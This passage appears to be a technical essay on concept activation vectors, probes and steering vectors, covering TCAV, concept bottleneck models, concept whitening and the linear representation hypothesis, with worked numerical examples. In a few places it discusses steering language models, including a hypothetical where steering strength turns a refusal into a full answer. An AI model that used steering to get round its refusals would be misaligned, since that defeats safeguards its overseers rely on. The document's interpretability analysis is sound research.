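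The zebra-and-truck network shows why this is a mistake. The zebra logit has a gradient of (2, 1) and the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0), so *S* is 2 for every photograph, including the plain white truck. The Würzburg rule would therefore count the truck as striped. For the truck logit, *S* is 0 even on a photograph of a zebra, so the rule would count the zebra's stripes as inactive. To find out whether a photograph shows stripes, one needs to compare the probe's weighted sum with its threshold of 2. The sum is 3 for the zebra and 1 for the truck.

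The table compares how the five texts treat TCAV and related methods, including concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before predicting a label. The entries for Mucsányi and colleagues cover only their sections on TCAV and linearisation, and those for Chen, Covert and Lee cover the part of their lecture on concepts.

| | Li | Mucsányi and colleagues | Chen, Covert and Lee | Ciravegna | University of Würzburg |
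| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Held-out classifier accuracy** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Accuracy by layer, with no mention of held-out images | Absent |
| **Random controls** | At least 10 random sets, compared with random CAVs | Comparison with random CAVs, in a caption | No significance test | No significance test | 500 runs, compared with 0.5 |
| **Choice of layer** | Try several; deeper layers separate better | No advice; shallow networks may fail | Results depend on it | Simple concepts at any depth, high-level ones later | Usually the last convolutional layer |
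| **Causal wording** | "Influence", "encouraging" | "Impact", "contributed" | "Relevant", "positively related" | "Influence", "importance" | "Influenced" |
| **Language models** | Few applications to text | Absent | "Possibly" text | As a source of concept descriptions; a laboratory on text | Absent |
| **The word "probe"** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| **Concepts as directions** | Unstated assumption | Needs good separation | One direction may not be enough | Unstated assumption | Unstated assumption |
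| **Intervention** | Editing a bottleneck model | Absent | Bottleneck models, StylEx | Bottleneck and embedding models | Absent |

The Alan Turing Institute's short reference page *Concept Activation Vectors* covers linearity better than most of these longer texts. It lists as a limitation that the method assumes concepts are linearly separable directions, which may not be true of all concepts. But it also suggests using TCAV to find out how much youth affects a model's hiring decisions, which the TCAV score can't measure because it only counts signs.

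### Finding concepts automatically

All five texts assume that someone chooses the concepts for TCAV. When labelled examples are too expensive, Li suggests automated concept-based explanation (ACE). In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues take 50 images of one class and cut each up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They stretch each of the resulting 7,250 segments to the network's input size and record its activation at a late layer. They then cluster segments with similar activations and discard those that fit their cluster badly. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and its segments serve as the concept images for an ordinary TCAV score.

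The groups made sense to people. When shown six segments, thirty participants picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on names for the groups. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested importance by changing the images. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They then pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random onto a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, including "zebra", the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time. These tests are much more direct than a TCAV score, because the researchers changed the images and observed the output. Some of the findings would be useful in an audit. For example, the most important concept for "basketball" was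 the players' jerseys, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained one.

Cutting images into segments can bias the explanations, according to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023). A stretched patch of fur, for example, is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its activation may be unusual too. Researchers still use ACE. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) tested a faster way of computing CAVs with both TCAV and ACE, and got explanations similar to those from the usual classifier.

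ACE gives students who later study language models a first example of looking for concepts without a list chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations into a large set of directions. Researchers then have to look at examples and decide what they have in common, as Ghorbani's participants did.

### Editing a concept in the middle of a network

In a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose the concepts before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the network in two parts. One part, *g*, turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each named concept, and the other, *f*, turns that list into a prediction. The prediction *f*(*g*(*x*)) therefore depends on the image only through those numbers. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have as many neurons as there are concepts and penalise wrong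 concept values during training, which requires concept labels for the training images.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports tests on knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models graded X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network but did slightly worse at identifying birds, with an error of about 20% compared with 17.5%.

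Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the ordinary networks, following Kim and colleagues. The probes were less accurate than the bottleneck at reading the concepts, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with 0.53 on the X-rays, and 9% compared with 3% on the birds. Ciravegna's second lecture reproduces the 0.68 under the label "TCAV [Probe]", although the probe involves no gradients or TCAV scores. The conclusion on the slide is that only explicit training can ensure that a model represents every concept. The figures support only a weaker conclusion, because an ordinary network may contain a concept in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

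Li makes a mistake similar to the Würzburg one, writing that each neuron in the bottleneck represents the importance of a concept. The neuron gives the predicted value of the concept, for example whether there is a bone spur. How much that value affects the grade depends on *f*, so a bottleneck model could detect bone spurs perfectly without using them to predict the grade.

The chapter comes closest to steering when Li mentions that users can change these neurons and see how the prediction responds. Koh and colleagues did this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two concepts on the X-rays reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. As in steering, someone changes numbers inside the network while it runs, and the remaining layers use the changed numbers.

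When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in training, inserting the true concept values made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate. The "bone spur" neuron no longer tracked quite what its label said, and *f* had learned to use whatever it did track. In another test they made *f* linear, and corrections helped less, even though accuracy beforehand was similar. They couldn't explain why. So good accuracy at reading a concept doesn't guarantee that editing it will work. In some of the bird models, each neuron produced an unbounded score instead of a yes or no, so they also had to choose how far to push it, much as anyone steering a language model must. They used the 5th or 95th percentile of the neuron's values in training.

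Koh and colleagues thought that probes on ordinary networks didn't allow this kind of editing. They argued that even with a direction that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change that concept alone. Chen, Covert and Lee's closing table gives the same impression, with "intervention" beside bottleneck models and "directional derivative" beside TCAV. But Kim and colleagues had already added whole CAVs to activations in 2017, so it is possible to push an ordinary network along a direction. It is harder to change one concept without changing others, and a student who has read Koh and colleagues will know to ask whether that happened.

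Ciravegna's second lecture goes one step further, to concept embedding models, a 2022 design that represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number. For each input, the model computes a vector **c**⁺ for the concept being present, a vector **c**⁻ for its absence, and a probability *p* that it is present. It then passes on the mixture

*p***c**⁺ + (1 − *p*)**c**⁻ = **c**⁻ + *p*(**c**⁺ − **c**⁻)

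The right-hand side shows that when an expert changes *p* from 0 to 1, the edit adds the vector **c**⁺ − **c**⁻, so it is a form of steering. This vector is different for each input, and the model was trained to use it. A steering vector in a language model is usually the same for every input, and the model was never trained to respond to it.

### Giving each concept its own axis

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) begin *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* with the objection that nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep each concept in one easily separated region, so a concept is not guaranteed to have a usable direction. Most of the teaching texts leave this objection out.

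Chen, Bei and Rudin give the example of a layer whose activations all lie far from zero. If pictures of aeroplanes cluster around (10, 1) and pictures of beds around (10, −1), the arrows from zero to the two clusters are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. This is a problem for anyone who uses a concept's average activation as its direction. It doesn't affect a CAV from a classifier with a free threshold, because the boundary between the clusters is horizontal and the CAV, at right angles to it, points straight up however far the clusters are from zero. Chen, Bei and Rudin accept that this case is fairly easy to fix. They are more worried about layers in which many neurons rise and fall together, because two unrelated concepts can then have similar directions and a class can seem equally sensitive to both.

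Concept whitening replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with a module that works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the average activation, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix **W** with **W**ᵀ**W** = **Σ**⁻¹, where **Σ** records how the neurons vary together. Afterwards every axis has the same spread and no two are correlated.
3. It rotates the axes so that pictures of the first concept have high values on the first axis, pictures of the second concept on the second, and so on. Rotation doesn't bring the correlations back.

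A trained network needs at most one more pass through its training data, and Chen, Bei and Rudin report accuracy on par with the original network's.

With this module in an early layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis picked out warm colours. The network couldn't yet represent an aeroplane, so the axis picked out the closest feature available. A probe for "airplane" in that layer might score quite well by relying on the same colours, and held-out pictures would reveal the problem only if some showed aeroplanes without a blue sky.

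Li recommends concept whitening for making a trained classifier "intrinsically interpretable". Its inventors claim only that it sheds light on what a network is doing, without giving a full understanding of its computations. The method also forces the concepts to lie at right angles, which suits unrelated concepts such as aeroplanes and beds better than related ones such as brown hair and black hair. Most alignment researchers study language models that somebody else has trained, so they have to work with the directions they find. When they compute those directions, they again have to choose between only subtracting averages and also correcting for correlated neurons.

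### What students take away

Slides leave out what the lecturer said aloud, and the Würzburg lecturer may well have corrected the definition of *S* in class. Exercises could matter more than the slides or the chapters, because a student who trains a CAV on 20 pictures and then tries it on new ones may learn more about probes than any of the texts explain. Ciravegna followed the second lecture with one lab on concept-based methods and another on explaining models of text, and Li directs readers to notebooks they can run.

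None of the five texts reports a test of what students understood. An instructor could easily run one by showing students the photograph of the plain white truck, telling them that its zebra logit has a positive sensitivity to stripes, and asking whether a probe would classify the photograph as striped.

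## The mathematics that joins and separates probes, concept vectors and steering vectors

Let *a* be the activation of one input at a chosen layer, *v* a direction in that layer, and *h* the part of the network that turns the activation into an output score, such as the zebra logit. The three uses of *v* are then:

- probing: score = *v* · *a* + *b*
- TCAV: *S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*
- steering: *E*(α) = *h*(*a* + α*v*) − *h*(*a*)

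The number *b* sets the probe's threshold, so a score above zero means the probe detects the concept. The number α is the steering strength.

The probing formula is the only one without *h*. Replacing every layer after the chosen one would therefore leave all probe scores unchanged, though it might completely change *S* and *E*, so high probe accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

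A probe also can't check a steering vector that points the same way. After steering, the probe's score is

*v* · (*a* + α*v*) + *b* = (*v* · *a* + *b*) + α|*v*|²

The last term is positive whenever α is positive, so the score rises whatever happens to the output. A student who steers a model with a "truth" direction therefore learns nothing about the model from seeing the matching probe's score rise.

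### From a tiny step to a real one

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value, its slope and its curvature there. Along the line *a* + α*v*, the output depends on the single number α, and

*h*(*a* + α*v*) = *h*(*a*) + α ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* + ½α² *v*ᵀ**H***v* + …

Here **H** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Subtracting *h*(*a*) and dividing by α gives

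*E*(α)/α = *S* + ½α *v*ᵀ**H***v* + …

As the steering strength α shrinks to zero, every term after *S* vanishes, so TCAV's sensitivity is the steering effect per unit of strength for a vanishingly small step. Kim and colleagues define *S* by this same limit, with ε in place of α.

Real steps have a finite size, so curvature can make their effect differ from what the slope predicts. Suppose that for some image the effect is *E*(α) = α − 0.5α². The slope at zero is 1, so TCAV counts this image as one where the concept favours the class. The effect rises to 0.5 at α = 1, returns to zero at α = 2, and falls to −4 at α = 4, where the slope alone would predict +4. In general, the curvature term is as large as the slope term at α = 2|*S*| / |*v*ᵀ**H***v*|, which is 2 here. The same failure occurs, with the signs reversed, in Martin's zebra photographs whose probability first fell and then rose.

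The slope stays accurate at much greater steering strengths in some directions than in others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated the curvature for three language models, using the log-probability of one chosen token as the output. In each of 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the strongest curvature they found was 50 to 3,727 times the weakest. Even if two steering vectors have the same length and slope, the slope could therefore become inaccurate at a much lower strength for one than for the other.

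They also split the curvature into two parts, one from the model's later layers and one from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. The softmax part remains even if every logit changes in a perfectly straight line. Suppose a model chooses between three next words, and steering changes their logits like this:

| Next word | Logit at strength α | Probability at α = 0 | At α = 3 | At α = 6 |
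| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "okay" | 4 | 95.0% | 33.3% | 0.2% |
| "good" | 1 + α | 4.7% | 33.3% | 4.7% |
| "great" | −2 + 2α | 0.2% | 33.3% | 95.0% |

The logit of "good" rises by 1 per unit of steering, yet its probability ends exactly where it began. A word's probability rises only while its logit rises faster than the average rate across all words, weighted by their current probabilities. As steering continues, "great" gains weight in that average until the average exceeds the rate for "good", and the probability of "good" starts to fall.

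Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern is normal in a simplified language model whose logits are linear in the activation. As steering strength increases, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the tokens with the most extreme slopes. The target concept's tokens peak at higher strengths than the others, so there is a range where steering favours the concept before the output collapses onto a few tokens. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too much for another. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens, which isn't true of real language, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in real models.

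### What a classifier has to cancel

So far *v* could be any direction. The usual CAV is a classifier's normal, the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary, which may not be the direction in which activations shift when the concept is present.

Take a layer with two neurons whose values are measured from their averages over plain photographs. The second neuron tracks the brightness of the photograph. The first responds to stripes, but it also picks up 0.8 of whatever the second one registers, plus some noise. Plain photographs average (0, 0) and striped ones (1, 0), so the difference in means is *d* = (1, 0). Within each group the neurons have the covariance matrix

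**Σ** = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

which records that each has a variance of 1 and that the two tend to rise and fall together.

If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with this covariance, the best linear classifier has weights *w* = **Σ**⁻¹*d*:

**Σ**⁻¹*d* = (1 / 0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] × (1, 0) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

This is parallel to (1, −0.8) and about 39 degrees away from the difference in means.

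Stripes don't affect the second neuron, but the classifier gives it a large negative weight because its value indicates how much of the first neuron's value comes from brightness. A bright plain photograph might give (1.6, 2). A classifier that used only the first neuron would label this photograph striped, because 1.6 is above the halfway mark of 0.5. Subtracting 0.8 × 2 brings the score to 0, so the photograph is classified as plain. With equally many plain and striped photographs, this correction raises accuracy from about 69% to about 80%, so (1, −0.8) is the better direction for a probe.

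Now let the gradient of the zebra logit be (0.5, 1) for every photograph. The sensitivities are:

- along the classifier's direction: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = −0.3
- along the difference in means: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5

The TCAV score is 0 with the first direction and 1 with the second. Adding stripes to a photograph raises the first neuron's activation by 1 on average and doesn't change the second neuron's, so the logit rises by 0.5. Moving along the classifier's direction adds stripes but also removes brightness, and losing brightness lowers the logit more than the stripes raise it. In a real network the gradient varies from photograph to photograph, so switching directions would usually change the score by less.

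Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, make the same point with a network whose output doesn't depend on the concept. Their linear model has weights (1, −1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), so the sensitivity should be zero. It is zero when the concept vector is the difference in means, but when the vector is a classifier's normal, the sensitivity is positive or negative depending on the angle of some unrelated variation in the data. Because the layers after the activation are linear, every image has the same sensitivity, so even a slight error in the direction sends the TCAV score to 0 or 1.

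### An older warning from brain imaging

Researchers who study brain recordings met this problem before TCAV existed. They train classifiers to tell from many sensors what a person is doing, such as imagining moving the left or right hand. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that it can be a serious mistake to take the sensors with large weights as the places where the relevant activity occurs.

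In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. The two sensors therefore get equally large weights, 1 and −1, although the second records no brain signal. In another example, a sensor with no information about the task gets twice the weight of the sensor that has it.

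Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a *filter* and how a signal appears across the sensors an *activation pattern*. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, while someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the filter, because the device only has to read the signal accurately. Probing is similar to building the device, since it also reads a signal. TCAV and steering are closer to the surgeon's case because both depend on what happens when the activation moves, but standard TCAV uses a filter.

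There is a formula for converting one into the other. For a single classifier with weights *w*, the pattern is proportional to **Σ**ₓ*w*, where **Σ**ₓ is the covariance of all the activations, with and without the concept. With equal numbers of striped and plain photographs, **Σ**ₓ in the two-neuron example is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], because the gap between the groups adds 0.25 to the first neuron's variance. Then

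**Σ**ₓ*w* ∝ (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0)

and the second neuron drops out. The result points along the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show is true in general for this kind of optimal classifier. A CAV trained on 50 photographs is not optimal, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a converted pattern is only as good as the model it came from.

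Pahde and colleagues offer an easier way to find the direction for a concept that is either present or absent. They predict the activations from the labels, rather than the labels from the activations. The best-fitting direction is then the difference in mean activations between examples with the concept and examples without it, which they call a pattern-CAV. An instructor can teach it by asking students to average the two groups of activations and subtract.

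The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because multiplying the filter by **Σ**ₓ then changes only its length. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin built into image classifiers, creates this condition.

Neuroscientists still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity but keeps only the size of each value, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the researcher coded the labels. TCAV keeps only the sign, so a slightly wrong direction can badly distort its results.

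### The difference in means can be wrong too

A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose the striped photographs are also brighter, which adds 1 to the second neuron and 0.8 to the first. The difference in means becomes (1.8, 1), and its sensitivity is 0.5 × 1.8 + 1 × 1 = 1.9, although the effect of stripes alone is still 0.5.

The classifier's direction is now roughly (1, −0.44), which gives a sensitivity of about 0.06, so it nearly misses an effect that the difference in means overstates almost fourfold. No formula can recover the effect of stripes from these two sets unless someone knows that brightness isn't part of the concept. Pairs of photographs that differ only in their stripes would solve the problem, if one can make them.

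### A setting that changes the answer

With thousands of neurons and only a few dozen examples, one can't compute **Σ**⁻¹ at all, because the examples don't vary in enough directions. The usual remedy is regularisation, which discourages the classifier from relying on fine detail in the data. Sadeghi and Becker use this version:

*w* ∝ (**Σ** + λ**I**)⁻¹*d*

Here **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0 this is the optimal classifier. As λ grows, the correlations matter less, and the direction turns towards the difference in means. In the original two-neuron example, where both groups are equally bright:

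| λ | Direction | Angle from the difference in means | *S* | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | −0.3 | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.1 | 76% |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 0.3 | 72% |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.5 | 69% |

The sensitivity changes sign at λ = 0.6. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy by four points and moves the TCAV score from 0 to 1. Most users would leave a setting like this at the software's default. The linear support vector machine in the original TCAV code uses a different regularisation formula, but Pahde and colleagues note that CAVs from classifiers in general are sensitive to regularisation strength.

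Sadeghi and Becker compared probing with steering in three language models, using the same family of directions for both. They found that for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

### Directions for reading and directions for moving

Changing the units of a neuron exposes a deeper difference between a classifier's weights and a difference in means. Divide the first neuron's values by 10 and let the next layer multiply them by 10 again. The network's outputs stay exactly the same. The gradient becomes (5, 1), because each unit of the first neuron now counts for ten times as much. Refitting the best classifier gives weights along (10, −0.8), and it labels every photograph as before. But its sensitivity is now

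10 × 5 + (−0.8) × 1 = 49.2

So the TCAV score has changed from 0 to 1 without any change in what the network computes or what the probe detects. The difference in means becomes (0.1, 0), and the sensitivity along it is still 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The product of a classifier's weights and a gradient depends on the unit of activation, because both give the change in a score per unit and so both grow when the unit gets larger. A difference in means is a displacement, measured in units of activation, so multiplying it by the gradient gives a change in the logit that is the same whatever the unit.

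Sadeghi and Becker have to respect this distinction when they transfer directions from one language model to another. They fit a matrix **M** that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and another matrix **N** that predicts A's from B's. A steering direction *δ* in A becomes **M***δ* in B. A probe's weights *w* become **N**ᵀ*w*, because applying the probe to B means first using **N** to map B's activation into A's space.

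Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before training removes the dependence on units, though Pahde and colleagues say that people training CAVs commonly skip this step. The 39-degree gap came from the correlation between the two neurons, so rescaling wouldn't have changed it, because both already had a variance of 1.

### What to differentiate when the output is a text

TCAV and the steering formula both require *h* to be a single number. A language model has no logit for a behaviour such as honesty, so the researcher has to construct *h* before using either formula.

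The simplest choice is the log-probability of a single token. For their curvature estimates, Azizi and colleagues use a target token at the first position the model generates, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal, as in "I can't help with that". This score is easy to differentiate, but "I'd be happy to help" begins with the same token, so a vector could raise the score while making refusals rarer. Azizi and colleagues compared their most and least curved directions with those from a variant that uses several tokens, and report a cosine similarity of 0.61. They take this as evidence that the choice of token matters little. The similarity is far higher than chance would give in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the directions are still about 52 degrees apart.

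Comparing two answers is more informative. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether they would say statements typical of a personality, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength, for strengths up to 3 in either direction for some personalities and up to 1.5 for others. Within those ranges, the slope at zero steering strength predicts the effect of actually steering the model.

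Measuring the same experiment's slope in probability could make a powerful steering vector look useless if the behaviour is rare. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1%, and steering adds 3 to its log-odds per unit of strength. The probability's slope at zero strength is 0.3 percentage points per unit, and extrapolating from that slope gives a rise of about 1 point at a strength of 3. But at that strength the log-odds rise from −6.9 to 2.1, which brings the probability to 89%.

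Outside the straight-line range, the share of matching answers in Bigelow and colleagues' tests drifted back to 50%. "Yes" was the matching answer for half of the statements, so a model whose answers no longer depended on the question would also score 50%. The straight line is an average over 100 sampled prompts for each condition, and individual prompts may not follow it.

Most behaviours need more than one word. One can fix a complete answer in advance and use its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Sadeghi and Becker do something like this for truthfulness, scoring true and false answers from an existing set of questions. They add the vector from the last token of the prompt onwards, including at the answer's own tokens. With the same vector going in at several positions, the slope becomes a sum:

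*S* = Σₜ ∇*h*(*a*ₜ) · *v*

Here *a*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and ∇*h*(*a*ₜ) is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation alone. The vector may help at one token and hurt at another, which the sum doesn't show. A fixed answer is also only one of many ways to say something true.

To cover all of them, one would have to work with the probability of the behaviour itself:

*P*(α) = Σ *p*(*y*; α) *r*(*y*)

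The sum runs over every possible text *y*. The model produces *y* with probability *p*(*y*; α) at steering strength α, and *r*(*y*) is 1 if a judge decides that the text shows the behaviour and 0 if not. There are too many texts to list, so in practice one samples answers with and without steering and compares the shares that show the behaviour. This estimates the effect of the full step, *P*(α) − *P*(0), without using a slope. One can also estimate the slope of *P* at zero from unsteered samples, but this is hard when the behaviour is rare. If one answer in 1,000 shows the behaviour, about nine in ten batches of 100 answers contain no example of it.

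The slope can also be zero because of how the model picks tokens. Researchers often have it choose the most probable token every time, so that the same prompt always gives the same text. Suppose the top token is 2 logits ahead of the second and steering narrows the gap by 0.5 per unit of strength. The model picks the same token until the strength reaches 4. Just above 4, it picks the second token instead, and everything it writes afterward follows from that token. The slope of the judge's verdict at zero strength is therefore exactly zero, even if a strength of 5 turns a refusal into a full answer.

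## The linear representation hypothesis and what concept vectors assume

The formulas for probing, TCAV and steering all take a direction *v* as given. Kim and colleagues justify looking for one by treating an explanation as a translation between two spaces. The network's space, *E*ₘ, has axes such as neurons. A person's space, *E*ₕ, has axes for concepts such as "striped". An interpretation is a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ, and Kim and colleagues call it a "linear interpretability" when *g* is linear. For an activation *a*,

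*g*(*a*) = **U***a*

where each row of the matrix **U** is the direction for one concept.

This assumes that each concept's score is a weighted sum of the neurons, so an activation halfway between those of a striped photograph and a plain one must get a score halfway between theirs. It also gives each concept a single number. *g* maps only from neurons to concepts, which is enough to read a concept from an activation but doesn't determine how to change the activation to add one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that *g* may be imperfect and won't cover every human concept.

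### Some concepts, most or all

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a weak version, in which networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, in which networks represent all features that way.

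A single counterexample refutes the strong version, that all concepts are directions, but nothing can refute the weak version, that some are, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept wasn't one of them. Someone who trains a probe for a new concept assumes something in between, that most concepts are directions. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of a model's concepts from which to calculate the share.

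Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, the layer, the data and the tolerated error. For example, "A linear function of this model's layer-15 activations sorts these film reviews into positive and negative with at most 5% error" could turn out to be false. Whether the model uses the information this function extracts is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

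In Lee and colleagues' classification, nearly 40 papers assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a linear method, while 11 offer supporting examples and six offer counterexamples. Textbooks that leave the assumption unstated follow the research literature.

### Reading and changing a concept in the same model

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from three things people mean by "linear representation":

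- **Subspace:** the difference between "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They work with the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a final activation λ. It also has a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary, and a word's logit is λ · γ(word). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

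λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If every such difference points the same way, that shared direction is already a linear probe for whether the next word will be female, without any training.

Steering needs a different direction. Suppose the word vectors have only two numbers:

| | English | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Male** | king (0, 0) | roi (1, 1) |
| **Female** | queen (1, 0) | reine (2, 1) |

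The gender direction is (1, 0) in both languages. Adding it to λ raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1, so the model also drifts towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" unchanged. So even in a perfectly linear model, the best direction for steering is 45 degrees away from the probe's.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can vary without the other, as gender and language can. Their causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that puts separable concepts at right angles, and it turns the probe's direction and the steering direction into the same vector. To estimate it they use the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary:

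steering direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × probe direction

For the four words above, this formula gives a multiple of (1, −1).

They need a special inner product because ordinary angles between these vectors are partly arbitrary. One can multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and undo the change in λ, and the model will produce exactly the same probabilities, so training can't single out one set of angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise this to say that a claim about a model should still hold after any change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Whether concepts are linear may be less arbitrary than the angles between them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same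 output probabilities or in none.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb tense, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each concept, they checked whether the difference between the words in each pair lined up with the average difference over the other pairs. These differences lined up much better than those between random words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. When they also steered the model on the prompt "Long live the" at a strength of 0.4, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

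Lining up better than random words is a fairly lenient test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a 2014 set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the problems in one collection of analogies but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Park and colleagues took 22 of their concepts from the larger collection.

The right angles are even weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that they appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Lee and colleagues agree that this weakens the result, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

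The account also covers only the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, whereas most probing and steering happens in the middle layers. Studies tend to find clearer linear structure in the middle layers than in the final one, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.

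### More concepts than neurons

A layer with 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022, networks make room by letting the directions overlap slightly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate it as a sum:

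*a* = *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + *x*₃*v*₃ + …

There are many more features than neurons, the directions *v* are nearly perpendicular, and for any one input most of the strengths *x* are zero.

The smallest example has three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is either off or on at strength 1. A feature's score is the dot product of its direction and the activation, as in a probe.

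| Features that are on | Activation | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap, or interference, changes every score, but a threshold of 0.25 still gives the right answer for each feature unless all three are on at once. Then they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when nothing is on. If each feature is on for a random 1% of inputs, all three are on in one input in a million.

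The overlap causes more problems for steering. If we add twice A's direction to the activation of an input with only B on, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and B's score falls from 1 to 0, so steering toward A has erased B.

With more neurons, the overlaps are much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/64. If 100 other features are on, together they shift a feature's score by about 0.16, compared with 1 for the feature itself. A steering vector ten times a feature's normal strength also shifts the score of every other feature by about 0.16, and there may be tens of thousands of them. Steering with even a perfectly accurate concept vector can therefore have side effects.

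### Where researchers have found directions

Lee and colleagues' supporting cases include the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, liberal and conservative perspectives, and truthfulness. In most of them, researchers picked a concept and then looked for its direction. These results show that many such directions exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

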